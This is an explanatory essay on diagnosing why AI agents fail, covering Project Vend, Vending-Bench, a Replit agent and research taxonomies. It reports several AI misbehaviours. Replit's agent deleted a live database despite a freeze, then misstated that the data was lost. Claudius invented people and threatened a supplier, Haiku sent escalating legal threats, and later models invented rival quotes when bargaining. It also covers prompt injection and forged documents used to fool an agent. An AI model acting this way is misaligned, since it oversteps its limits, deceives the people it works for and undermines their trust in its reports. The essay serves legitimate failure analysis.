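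On 31 March 2025, according to Anthropic, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and said it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and inventing a meeting in which everything was explained as a joke.

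Anthropic does not know what triggered this. Each false claim built on the one before, as one would expect from self-conditioning, and nobody had asked Claudius to be a person. Sorting mistakes into consistent and erratic does not reveal their cause, because an agent may guess differently every time when it lacks a fact and may repeat the same error when its reasoning has a blind spot.

### The drinks offer and the price of cola

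The $100 offer for a $15 six-pack of Irn-Bru could have made Claudius's shop up to $85 before delivery costs. The arithmetic is easy, but Anthropic does not report that Claudius ever looked up the price, so it may not have known the six-pack cost $15. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, so if it didn't know the price, its mistake was failing to plan one obvious search.

Habit explains this at least as well as weak reasoning does. Claudius said it would keep the request "in mind for future inventory decisions", which is how a polite assistant closes a conversation when it has no task to do. Its instructions were also to stock popular products, and one person's request for a Scottish soft drink doesn't show that the drink is popular. Or Claudius may have taken the offer for a joke, which would have been reasonable in that office. One could test this by showing the same model the offer and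 asking whether the shop should accept. If it recommended looking up the price and making the sale, then Claudius was able to do the reasoning but had not started it.

Selling Coke Zero for $3 was a clearer reasoning failure, because a customer had reminded Claudius that employees could get the same drink free. Claudius only had to infer that few people would pay and then lower the price or stock something else, but it did neither.

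Claudius may have had a habit of leaving prices alone, which would explain this better than an urge to please. It raised a price because of high demand only once all month, when it moved Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95. Claudius may also have reached the right conclusion and failed to act on it, like the model with the buttons. Or the price may have been sensible because enough people bought the cola for convenience, but Anthropic published no sales figures for it.

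### The misread deliveries

The collapses in the original Vending-Bench began with a small mistake. The agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date, but the goods often arrived later in the day. A person who found the storeroom empty would probably have waited for the email announcing the delivery.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not wait. It also misremembered a rule, thinking the business would fail after ten days without sales rather than ten days without paying the daily fee. It searched for a support team that did not exist, announced that it was closing the business, and then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account. It reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the software prompted it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead, although it still had $476.

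Backlund and Petersson describe other agents that made the same first mistake and then failed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent a threat every day, cutting the deadline from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The goods had been in its storeroom for most of that time. The worst run of o3-mini ended with about 1,300 messages in which the model described its tool requests in ordinary sentences, which the software could not carry out.

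The agents lacked one fact, the hour of delivery, which explains their first failed attempt. They could still have recovered by checking the storeroom again. The collapse happened because they didn't revise a conclusion that this simple check would have disproved.

Haiku may have made that failure worse by continuing the pattern of its own previous emails, which would explain why its deadlines kept getting shorter. Qwen3-8B similarly kept counting from a wrong number. The software added to the problem by answering each refusal with the same instruction to continue, which gave the model nothing new to reason about.

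One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave up but then recovered. Hundreds of messages later, it began to write about itself as a character in a story. In the story, the agent reread an old email and noticed that it was dated after its attempt to fill the machine. It worked out that the goods must have arrived after that attempt, stocked the machine and made some sales. The model was therefore capable of the inference all along, at least occasionally, but for most of the run it failed to look at the evidence again.

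### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin published screenshots of the exchange that followed, in which the agent wrote that it had broken his instruction and had panicked. It also wrote that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

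The agent could repeat the freeze instruction after the deletion, so ignorance of the freeze does not explain the mistake. However, the instruction may not have been in its context window when it acted, and the screenshots don't show whether it was. If it was, the agent either failed to infer that the command counted as a change or realized it did and ran the command anyway.

The agent's statement that it panicked is weak evidence for any of these explanations. A model asked to explain a disaster produces a plausible explanation, and panic is one a person might give. The agent's account of events was also unreliable, since it made a false claim about the restoration.

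Habit from ordinary programming is a strong alternative explanation. Coding agents spend much of their time running commands to get a program working, and deleting everything in a test database and starting again is often harmless. An agent used to doing this could do the same where it would be disastrous, without considering the freeze. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. This protects the live data whether the agent reasoned badly, forgot the freeze or acted from habit, so even a perfect record since then would not show which one caused the deletion.

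## How researchers classify agent failures

The deleted database and the tungsten cubes each have several possible causes, and a reader who already favours one will probably find evidence for it in the record. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to diagnose failures more systematically by collecting failed runs, defining a fixed set of categories and labelling each failure.

### Five classifications

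Later researchers often build on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST, 2025), which sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 kinds in three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports rates of 11.8% for disobeying the task's instructions and 6.8% for failing to ask for clarification.

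Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, gave 34 small programming tasks to three agent frameworks, each with two models. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. They found 19 causes of failure and grouped them by whether the agent was planning, carrying out the plan or writing its answer.

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) read 142 failed runs in which agents handled airline bookings, shop orders, files, business data and medical records. Their six categories distinguish between agents that did not find the information they needed, agents that found it but used it wrongly, and agents that ran out of turns or tokens.

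In February 2026, Barke, Goyal and colleagues at Microsoft published *AGENTRX*. In each of 170 failed runs, they looked for the first error from which the agent never recovered and gave it one of nine labels.

The newest of the five, *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, September 2026), uses ten categories for faults in reasoning, control flow (such as stopping too early or repeating the same steps) and action. The researchers planted faults in successful runs to build a test set of 303 failures with known causes.

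| Classification | What it sorts by | Category closest to a knowledge gap | How common it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Design, coordination or checking | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | Phase of the task | Not using a tool, often for lack of knowledge | No figure given |
| Song and colleagues | Finding information, using it, or running out of resources | Failing to find data in the environment | 25% (GPT-4.1 only) |
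| Barke and colleagues | Type of the first unrecoverable error | "Under-specified user intent" | 12% |
| Bi and colleagues | Reasoning, control flow or action | "Insufficient context" | Set by the researchers |

These percentages depend heavily on the tasks. In Barke and colleagues' data, incomplete requests caused a third of the failures in retail customer service and none in open-ended web and file work. Across all 170 runs, the most common error was misreading a tool's output (about 31%), followed by departing from the instructions or the plan (24%). In Song and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1 also failed more often by mishandling information it already had (25 of 53 failures) than by not finding it (16).

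The categories also depend on which systems researchers study. Some of MAST's categories can't apply to an agent working alone, because they describe one agent ignoring another's input or withholding information from it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that agents that keep private information can fail in ways MAST doesn't cover, such as never discovering that another agent could have done the job.

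### How far annotators agree

Barke and colleagues derived their categories from the runs. Three annotators read each run step by step and wrote a short description of every failure they saw, then merged similar descriptions until new runs showed no new kinds of failure. Finally, they finalized the definitions and used them to label the remaining runs.

To check that the definitions were clear, the three labelled 30 runs independently and reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.89. MAST's three annotators reached 0.88 on 15 runs. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

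κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators give the same label to 92% of runs, and chance alone would make them agree on 25%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.89. Lu and colleagues instead resolved their disagreements by discussion. Bi and colleagues inserted the faults themselves and checked the altered runs by hand.

A kappa near 0.9 is high, but it shows only that people apply the definitions the same way. Three annotators could agree that Mona failed to ask about the stove without knowing why.

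A label may not identify what made a run fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* compared failed and successful runs and found MAST's "incorrect verification", meaning that an agent approved faulty work, in both. The label applied to 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones with the model GPT-OSS-120B, and to 66% and 14% with Gemini 3 Flash. Approving faulty work probably does some harm, since it is more common in failed runs, but many runs succeed despite it.

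### Choosing the step to blame

Most failed runs in Barke and colleagues' web and file tasks contained at least two errors, so an annotator has to decide which one to blame for the failure. In one run, agents had to compare documents from the web, but the browsing agent could not access them. Who&When, an earlier test set, labels this error, at step 3, as the cause of the failure. The agent in charge then passed the job to another agent, which downloaded a file and at step 33 tried to open it at an address that did not exist. Barke and colleagues blame step 33 because the agents had recovered from every earlier error.

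The explanation for the collapses in the simulated vending business also depends on which error counts as the cause. If it is the first error, these runs failed because the agent did not know the hour of delivery. Under Barke and colleagues' rule, they failed because the agent did not check the storeroom again. Bi and colleagues pick the error that best explains the final outcome, which would probably also be the failure to check the storeroom again.

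The rule about recovery seems better for judging whether ignorance makes plans fail. If an agent notices that it lacks a fact and then looks it up, it loses some time, but the plan hasn't failed.

### What the categories leave out

All five classifications describe what went wrong in a run, and mostly where, but provide little information about what in the agent's training or design caused it. Lu and colleagues, for example, classify a full context window under the answer-writing phase because the problem appears then. Someone looking for memory failures would have to collect them from several categories.

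Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, trace failures closer to their origin by assigning each one to the model, the scaffold, the environment or the grader that scored the run. This distinction can matter a great deal. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, moved several benchmarks into a shared scaffold and compared the results with the published scores. On retail customer service, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. Many of those failures must have depended on how well the model suited the software around it, though each would look like the agent's mistake in the record.

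Even when a label attributes a failure to the model, it doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact or followed a trained habit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's tests, sorts the model's shortcomings in research work into fabricating information, ignoring corrections, skipping easy checks and failing to follow instructions. These labels don't separate the two causes either.

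"Cheap verification skipped" is the most useful of these labels here, because it applies only where the agent could easily have checked. It would fit Claudius offering a security guard less than the minimum wage. The label rules out a knowledge gap in the strict sense, but it doesn't show whether Claudius skipped a quick search out of eagerness, habit or poor planning.

### No category for saying yes too readily

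None of the five has a main category for excessive compliance, though they do have categories for the opposite fault. MAST includes disobeying the task and ignoring another agent's input, Song and colleagues have "user instruction following failure", and Bi and colleagues have "instruction unfollowing". Barke and colleagues' category for departing from a plan covers unnecessary extra actions. That comes close to describing Claudius trying to hire a guard, but not Claudius granting a discount because somebody wanted one.

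The test tasks explain much of this. In most of them the user's request is the goal, so an agent cannot fail by being too willing to do what the user wants. Customer service is an exception, because the airline or shop has rules that customers may want the agent to bend. If the agent gives in, researchers will probably label the failure as a rule violation.

Song and colleagues found that such rule violations made up 21% to 50% of failures in airline bookings, depending on the model. When they gave the model the rule without the surrounding text, it applied the rule correctly. They conclude that the surrounding text had distracted it. But removing that text may also remove the customer's request for a change, so an agent that knew the rule but gave in to the customer could produce the same result. Eagerness to please cannot explain all the violations, because the agent sometimes refused changes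 that the rules allowed.

The absence of a category is therefore not evidence of how often agents are too compliant. To count such cases, a researcher would have to go back to the runs and check, for each broken rule, whether anyone had pressed the agent to break it.

### Insufficient context and invented information

Several categories sound like knowledge gaps but are defined more broadly or more narrowly. Barke and colleagues use "under-specified user intent" only when a specific piece of information appears nowhere in the record up to that step and the agent went ahead without it or did not ask for it. Many failures with this label are therefore failures to ask, which count as poor judgment whenever somebody could have answered.

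Song and colleagues' category for failing to find data has a similar problem. In most of its cases with GPT-4.1, the tool returned only some of a patient's medical records, and the agent did not realize that there were more, though one more request would have retrieved them. All ten of these failures disappeared when the tool also reported how many records existed.

Bi and colleagues' formal definition of "insufficient context" requires the agent to state that information is missing and a check of the record to confirm it. The label therefore can't apply when an agent doesn't notice its own ignorance. This excludes most of the famous mistakes in the shops and the café, where the agent acted as if it knew enough.

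Barke and colleagues use the label "invention of new information" when an agent fills a gap with something made up, which accounts for 10% of the failures they classified. The label would also fit the nonexistent payment account in Project Vend. It shows that the agent relied on a false statement, but not whether the correct information was available or whether the agent made something up to avoid disappointing a customer.

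### One egg order under three classifications

Mona's order of 120 eggs for a café without a stove shows how much the label depends on the scheme.

Barke and colleagues publish a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each category. Mona's order counts as under-specified intent because a specific piece of information was missing (whether the kitchen had a stove), it was absent from everything Mona had received, as far as anyone has reported, and Mona went ahead without getting it. However, the questions for invented information also get three yeses, because Mona assumed that the café could cook eggs and nothing in its text supported this. The annotator may choose only one label, and either would be defensible.

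In Bi and colleagues' scheme, the order fits "wrong context", which covers information an agent has improperly assumed. It cannot be a case of insufficient context, because Mona never said that anything was missing. Song and colleagues would most naturally call it a failure to explore the environment, since Mona had not gathered a fact the task required.

Each label suggests a different repair. Under-specified intent suggests that Andon Labs should have described the kitchen in its instructions. Wrong context suggests using a model that checks its assumptions. Failed exploration suggests changing the tools, for example by listing the café's equipment on the ordering page. Any of these repairs might have prevented the order, so finding that one works would not show that its label was right.

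### Models that read the record and name the cause

Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 62.5 hours on 170 runs, or about 22 minutes on each. No company could do this for every failure of an agent with millions of users, so researchers have tried to automate it. In automatic attribution, a language model acting as a judge reads the record of a failed run and identifies the responsible step, the category of failure, or both.

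Judges do reasonably well when they only have to apply familiar labels. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), MAST's judge gave the same answer as human experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The paper also reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main label in its own runs. Judges have more trouble with finer distinctions. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three judges given the same final answers and correct solutions still disagreed about the detailed causes.

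Barke and colleagues' system, AgentRx, helps the judge by checking each step first. It turns the rules of the task and the results of earlier steps into small tests. If an agent reports 11 available T-shirts, for instance, AgentRx recounts them from the shop's data. The judge then receives a list of the failed tests. With GPT-5 as the judge, this raised the share of runs given the right category from 31–59% to 46–66%, depending on the type of task.

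The judge did worst on incomplete requests, the category that matters most here. They caused 13 of the 39 failures in retail customer service, more than any other cause, and the judge identified none of them correctly in three attempts at each, with or without the list of failed tests. Missing facts are hard to find in a record because the judge has to detect something that is not there. Automatic counts of agent failures may therefore understate how often agents lacked information.

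Bi and colleagues planted faults in agent runs. GPT-5.1 named the right category of fault in 18% of these runs when it simply read the record. Their own system, AgentScope, turns the record into a structured list of steps and then checks it for each kind of fault separately. Its answers included the right category in 46% of runs, but it could name several categories per run. It found the exact step where the fault occurred in 31% of runs.

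These records are short compared with those from a month of running a shop. Raj and colleagues collected 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens and argue that the main difficulty at this length is finding the evidence. A judge tends to settle on the first plausible fault without reading most of the record. They therefore used three further rounds to tell the judge to challenge its diagnosis and look at material it had not yet examined.

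They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (how many of the judge's labels are right) and recall (how many of the true labels it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.471 to 0.608 with the extra searching, but only to 0.479 when the researchers just asked it to reconsider. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either method. On another set of long runs, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 judged about as well as the stronger Claude Fable 5.

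Some of the 50 runs failed because of a defect in the test, such as a grader that did not match the instructions. On its first reading, Opus 4.8 identified only 5% of these failures. After one more round it identified half, without wrongly reporting a test defect in any other run. A quick reading of the café's record might also miss faults in Andon Labs' set-up.

Almost all these scores measure agreement with a human who read the same record. If the record doesn't show whether an agent gave in or got confused, even a judge with a perfect score would only reproduce the human's guess. Planted faults avoid this problem because the researchers know what they changed, but they may not resemble the faults an agent produces by itself.

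### Asking the agent what went wrong

After deleting a database, Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked. A model keeps no record of its own between steps, so it has to explain an earlier action mostly from the text of the conversation, which an outsider can also read. We could test an explanation by giving the same record to a different model and asking why "it" deleted the database. If that model also wrote that it had panicked, we would learn nothing about the first agent from its explanation.

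The way people ask about a failure also affects the explanation they get. An agent that tends to agree will probably accept a cause the question suggests, as Luna may have done when Andon Labs asked whether its worker was the right fit. Raj and colleagues found a related weakness in their judges. When a judge had already read a short record in full, telling it to keep challenging its diagnosis made the diagnosis worse, and GPT-5.5's score on Who&When fell from 0.516 to 0.437. An agent that gives a new explanation every time somebody doubts the last one may be responding only to the doubt.

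Text that a model writes before it acts is better evidence. The agent that invented a pricing team had noted beforehand that it had no names, so it already had the relevant fact. But such notes are often incomplete. Raj and colleagues point out that the reasoning of many commercial models is hidden, so the decisive error may not be visible to anyone outside the company.

Some explanations given after the event are still useful because they contain claims that someone can check. Bi and colleagues accept an agent's statement that information was missing only after searching the record for that information. Similarly, if the agent that deleted the database said it had never received the order to make no changes, Replit could check the exact text the model had when it ran the command, but no log could confirm that the agent panicked.

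## Experiments that can tell the causes apart

A record of a failed run shows what the agent did, but finding out why requires an experiment that changes one thing and checks whether the agent still makes the same mistake. If Mona keeps ordering eggs after reading that the café has no stove, not knowing about the stove was not the only reason for the order.

In an intervention test, the experimenter changes one suspected cause, holds everything else fixed, runs the agent many times and compares the failure rates. The suspected cause contributed to the failure if changing it alone makes the failure rarer:

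effect of a cause = failure rate before the change − failure rate after changing only that cause

The definition uses rates because a model can respond differently to the same text each time, so one good run after a change may be luck.

### Changing only one thing

Holding the rest fixed is the hard part, because every obvious intervention tends to change something else as well.

| Suspected cause | What the experimenter changes | What may change by accident |
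|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Adds the fact to the agent's text | The agent's attention, since the new line hints that the fact matters |
| Eagerness to please | Gives firmer instructions, or trains the model differently | Its knowledge, if the instructions also mention a price or a rule |
| Limited memory | Lengthens the context window, or always displays a record | The amount of text the model has to sort through |
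| Weak reasoning | Allows more reasoning, or substitutes a stronger model | Memory, if the reasoning fills the window, or the manners and knowledge that come with a new model |

Suppose Andon Labs adds the line "There is no stove" to Mona's instructions and the egg orders stop. The line supplied a fact, but it also drew Mona's attention to cooking. A tester could separate these effects by giving some copies of the agent a full list of the kitchen's equipment, without a stove on it. If the list works as well as the added line, Mona needed the fact, but if only the added line works, Mona mostly needed the reminder.

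A change can also prevent a failure without addressing its cause. A rule requiring human approval of purchases stopped one of Andon Labs' agents from reselling MacBooks for $5, and would have done so whether the agent was gullible, forgetful or bad at arithmetic. An experiment to identify the cause has to target the agent's decision rather than block the result.

It helps to run the test in reverse by taking a fact away from an agent that succeeds. Tang and colleagues hid facts from agents that could otherwise plan well, and unworkable plans became far more common. This shows that a missing fact can ruin a plan, but not that one ruined any particular plan in a shop.

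### When two causes combine

Two causes can work together to produce a blunder. Suppose an agent sells a metal cube below cost in 60% of runs. Testers can show it what the cube cost, tell it to be firmer with customers, or do both.

| | Ordinary instructions | Firmer instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost not shown | 60% | 30% |
| Cost shown | 50% | 5% |

Showing the ordinary agent the cost removes only 10 points, because an agent eager to please may see the cost and give the discount anyway. Showing it to a firm agent removes 25 points, because a firm agent tries to protect the profit margin but can't calculate it without the cost.

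How much of the 55-point improvement comes from the fact therefore depends on which change comes first. A team that showed the cost first would credit it with 10 points and firmness with 45. A team that started with firmness would credit it with 30 points and the cost with 25. The Shapley method, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of cooperation among the players of a game, averages over the possible orders:

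fact: (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points

firmness: (45 + 30) / 2 = 37.5 points

The two shares add up to 55, and the remaining 5% of runs fail for some other reason.

An average is a fair way to divide credit, but it can be a poor prediction of how much a particular agent will improve. No actual agent in this example should be expected to gain 17.5 points from the fact. An agent that is already firm gains 25 points, which eliminates most of its remaining failures.

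The method also gets expensive. Testing two causes takes four conditions, and testing all four causes in the first table would take 16. Each condition also needs many runs. With 25 runs in each, chance would typically shift the measured difference between a 60% and a 50% failure rate by about 14 points, which is more than the 10-point difference itself. With 400 runs, the typical shift is about 3.5 points. At GPT-6 Astra's $810 in fees for one simulated year of vending, 400 runs in each of four conditions would cost about $1.3 million. Repeating a single decision many times is much cheaper than repeating a whole year.

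### The model that lost its business training

Anthropic has changed the training of a real model in a way that bears on these causes, though it did so for another reason. Claude Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting other agents that try to cheat it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the company found that this training had inadvertently made the model more dishonest and misaligned in other ways, and left it out of the new version.

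The new version then did badly at running a simulated vending machine. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left the machine mostly empty. In the arena version of the test, where agents with neighbouring machines compete for customers, it priced Coke well above its rivals, which it described in its reasoning as "premium positioning", and would not lower the price even when sales stopped.

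Opus 4.8 was better than its predecessor at most other things. On AutomationBench, where agents carry out office workflows in business software, it scored 15.5%, up from its predecessor's 9.9%. We would expect removing a narrow piece of training to cause a narrow loss like this one, in bargaining and spotting fraud.

Still, the two models probably differed in more than one part of their training. Opus 4.8 also did poorly on Blueprint-Bench 2, another of Andon Labs' tests. The original Blueprint-Bench asked models to turn photographs of flats into floor plans, and business training seems unlikely to help with that. A clean test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the business component and one without, and have both run the same machine.

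### Why thinking longer made it worse

The low score surprised Andon Labs enough that it ran the test again with a different effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. When it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic told users that "max" effort would spend more tokens to get better results. In the vending test, this was true only of the older model:

| | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---:|---:|
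| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

These are final bank balances. Raising effort from High to Max increased Opus 4.7's balance by almost $3,000 and reduced Opus 4.8's by almost as much, so the gap between the models grew from about $2,200 to $7,900. As in the invented example, the size of one factor's effect depends on the other factor.

Andon Labs hypothesizes that the cause is memory. Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at Max as at High, and these filled the context window faster. The scaffold therefore had to compact the text more than twice as often, and the agent may have lost more information each time.

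The same figures limit how much the hypothesis can explain. Opus 4.7 at Max used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.8 at High, so compaction should have affected both about equally. Yet Opus 4.7 finished with $5,150 more, which is about two thirds of the gap between the models at Max. Most of that difference must come from something other than the extra reasoning and any forgetting it caused. The calculation is rough because Anthropic gives a single balance for each setting and results on this test vary widely between runs.

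Compaction may not even explain the remaining third. Longer reasoning can do harm in other ways, and Hägele and colleagues found that models were more erratic in their unusually long attempts at a question. Opus 4.8 also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times in a run and built up a dozen overlapping notes, with names such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". Forgetting that a note exists could well lead an agent to write another, but so could disorganisation.

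Andon Labs could test whether compaction or the reasoning itself lowered the balance by keeping Opus 4.8 at Max and enlarging its context window until it compacted no more often than at High. If the balance rose to about $5,800, compaction would be the likely cause. If it stayed near $3,000, the reasoning would be the more likely cause. Forcing the agent at High to compact twice as often would be a useful check.

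### Knowledge, skill or attitude

Even if the missing training explains most of the decline, that training might have taught facts, such as what a case of cola costs wholesale or that fraudsters like to charge membership fees. It might instead have taught a skill, such as getting through a long negotiation without conceding too early, or an attitude, such as suspicion of strangers who ask for money.

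A difference in knowledge is the least convincing of these explanations. Anthropic found that the two models had comparable scores on four tests of recalling facts without looking anything up, once wrong answers counted against them. Those tests did not cover the vending trade, so the training may still have taught some useful facts. But agents in this simulation can search the internet, and a model with as much general knowledge as its predecessor should be able to look up facts such as the price of a soft drink without special training.

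The change in honesty suggests that the cause was attitude. A list of wholesale prices would not make a model dishonest, but practice at beating other agents could. Opus 4.7 may even have got some of its low prices by lying, since inventing a cheaper offer from a rival supplier is an effective way to bargain. Andon Labs found no such deception by Opus 4.8.

However, Opus 4.8 did not become more agreeable in general. In Anthropic's tests, it was better than Opus 4.7 at rejecting false assumptions in a question and at reaching the right answer when a user pressed it to accept a wrong one. It was also less likely to contradict its own stated belief under pressure. And it was not at all eager to please the customers who wanted cheaper Coke. So its payments to fraudulent suppliers had a more specific cause than a wish to agree with people.

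Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an agent that reads it. A fraudulent supplier's email is a similar threat because it also reaches the agent from outside while it is working. Perhaps the training had made Opus 4.7 more careful with material from strangers, although Anthropic does not connect the two results.

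The vending test could separate the three possibilities fairly cheaply:

- Give Opus 4.8 a page of typical wholesale prices and common frauds. If it then pays normal prices and avoids the frauds, it lacked facts.
- Show it a fraudulent email on its own and ask whether the offer is genuine. If it recognises the fraud here but pays in the simulation, it had the knowledge and did not use it.
- Tell it to distrust every new supplier and never to accept a first offer. If that works, the problem was mostly attitude.

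If none of these helps much, the model probably lacks a skill it can learn only through practice. Until someone runs such tests, the best guess seems to be that both skill and attitude contribute to the blunders.

In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that a later model, Claude Opus 5, had won a contest between three models with an average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that the model also invented competitors' quotes when it bargained. Business success and dishonesty returned together, which fits the idea that models learn them from the same kind of practice. But Opus 5 is a new model in a different contest, so this result can't replace a test of Opus 4.8 with the missing component restored.

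### Replaying a decision from real life

Real businesses are even harder to compare than simulated ones. Andon Labs' four radio stations started with the same instructions and budget and differed only in the model, but they were a controlled experiment only on the first day. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that the station run by GPT mentioned real politicians and other political entities 1.3 times a day on average, while every other station passed 100 mentions on several days. Stations that sound so different attract different listeners, and a request that reaches one may never reach the others.

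A real business happens only once, which Petersson calls the "N=1 problem". A simulation can be repeated, but the agent may notice that it is in one. Petersson's solution is to copy the agent's whole history up to a chosen moment and continue from there in simulation, as many times as necessary. Every model then starts from the same past and faces the same decision.

The trials with the marching song "Erika" used this method, with 25 trials per model. Gemini played the song about half the time, but with so few trials, its true rate could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused, but a model that would play the song one time in ten could also refuse all 25 times by luck. Grok nearly always played it, and the gap between it and those two models is far too large to be chance.

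The replay also casts doubt on the station's explanation. When listeners complained, the Gemini station apologised on air and said it had played "Erika" by mistake, believing it was folk music. That would make the cause missing or unused knowledge. In some replays, however, Gemini played the song after noting its history, so it could make the same choice even when it had that information. The original broadcast may still have been an innocent mistake, since the runs differed.

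Comparing models could not have shown this, because models differ both in what they know and in how readily they comply. To measure the causes in Gemini, Andon Labs would have to keep the model fixed and vary the request. It could give some copies a sentence about the German army's use of the song, others a firmer rule about offensive music, and others both, as in the cube example.

Copying the history complicates the results, because each model read the Gemini station's past broadcasts as if it had made them itself, and Sinha and colleagues found that models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier output. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 therefore refused even though the history may have made refusal less likely. Grok's result is harder to interpret, since Grok might have behaved better or worse with its own history.

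The method works only if the agents do not suspect they are in a simulation. Petersson reports that copies show much less suspicion, especially in the first few turns. During his talk he asked a fresh copy of the San Francisco store's agent whether it was in a simulation, and it said it ran a real shop on Union Street. This is weak evidence, because a suspicious agent could have given the same answer.

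Anthropic found more systematic support for this when it asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely various transcripts were to be tests. The model easily told fully invented sessions from real ones, but had more trouble when a session was almost entirely a transcript of real work, with only a few invented turns at the end. A replay should therefore be most convincing for a single decision, like a song request, and less so for the weeks of trading that follow.

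### The café before and after its change of model

Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.5 at the Stockholm café changed the model, but almost everything else changed too, because Gemini had run the café during the publicity around the café's launch. The café took in roughly $9,000 under Gemini, more than $5,700 of it by the time Daily Sabah published *Meet Mona* (2026) in May. If the $5,700 covers only the first few weeks, as seems likely, sales were already slowing before GPT-5.5 took over.

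Slower trade would make the new model look worse than it was, but the stock it inherited may have made it look better. The profit figures leave out fixed costs, so they depend mainly on sales and suppliers' bills. A manager who inherits thousands of napkins can go a long time without buying any, so the loss could shrink for a while because Gemini had already paid for the supplies. Nobody has published the stock figures that would show how large this effect was.

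The two best-known stories from the café have a similar flaw. Gemini received the request for a 99% discount and GPT-5.5 received the influencer's offer of publicity, so part of the contrast may come from the customers. Andon Labs could copy the café's history and send both messages to both models many times. To compare the café's accounts under each model, it could alternate the models from week to week, which would spread the effects of weather, publicity and leftover stock more evenly between them.

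### Too many improvements at once

Project Vend's second phase has the opposite problem from the café, in that the shop clearly improved but too many changes could explain why. Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases were not clearly separated, because it kept adjusting the set-up throughout.

The changes included newer models, a display of what each item had cost, a web browser, a rule to check prices before quoting them, a chief executive, and a laser engraver. These six alone, each either present or absent, give 64 combinations. Anthropic observed only a few of them, in a fixed order, while its employees were losing interest in haggling. If losses on discounts fell in a week when customers stopped asking for discounts, the agent may not have changed.

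A smaller experiment would start from the finished set-up and switch off one change at a time, which needs only six further trials. This can mislead when two changes do the same job. If the cost display and the price-checking rule can each prevent a sale below cost, removing either one makes no difference, and both look useless. The testers would have to remove both at once to find out that the shop needed at least one.

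The closest thing to a direct comparison took place outside Anthropic, when the company let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the set-ups from both phases. The first set-up gave in to talk of its communist roots. Against the second, the reporters used forged board notes to suspend its supervisor, a role the first set-up didn't have. The second may have been harder to fool, since the reporters forged documents this time, but they had also had practice by then, which makes the two attempts difficult to compare.

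The cost display was the change that most directly addressed missing facts. It removed both ignorance and forgetting as reasons for selling existing stock at a loss. If Anthropic had added only this display for a month, the remaining sales below cost would have measured how much of the problem had other causes.

### Classifying a single blunder: the metal cubes

Most mistakes happen once, in a business that nobody can rerun from the start. An investigator can still narrow down the cause by starting with the evidence that is easiest to gather and working toward the hardest. Claudius's sale of tungsten cubes below cost in the first phase is a good test case.

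The first step is to split the blunder into separate decisions, because "selling cubes at a loss" covers several that may have different causes. Claudius quoted prices for cubes without researching them, and it gave one cube away. It may also have kept a low price after the supplier's bill arrived.

The next step is to find the exact text the model had at each decision. If the purchase price was in the context window, the agent neither lacked the figure nor had forgotten it. If the price had been there earlier but had dropped out, limited memory is the most likely cause. If it had never been there, the question is whether the agent could have obtained it. Claudius fairly clearly could have, because Anthropic had given it a web search tool and a way to keep notes. So when it quoted a price without research, it did not strictly have a knowledge gap, even though it may not have known what a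 cube would cost.

We don't need an experiment to rule out ignorance of the price as the reason Claudius gave away a tungsten cube, because giving it away loses money whatever the cube costs. Claudius would have needed some other reason, such as a belief that gifts attract customers. The simplest is an urge to please the person asking.

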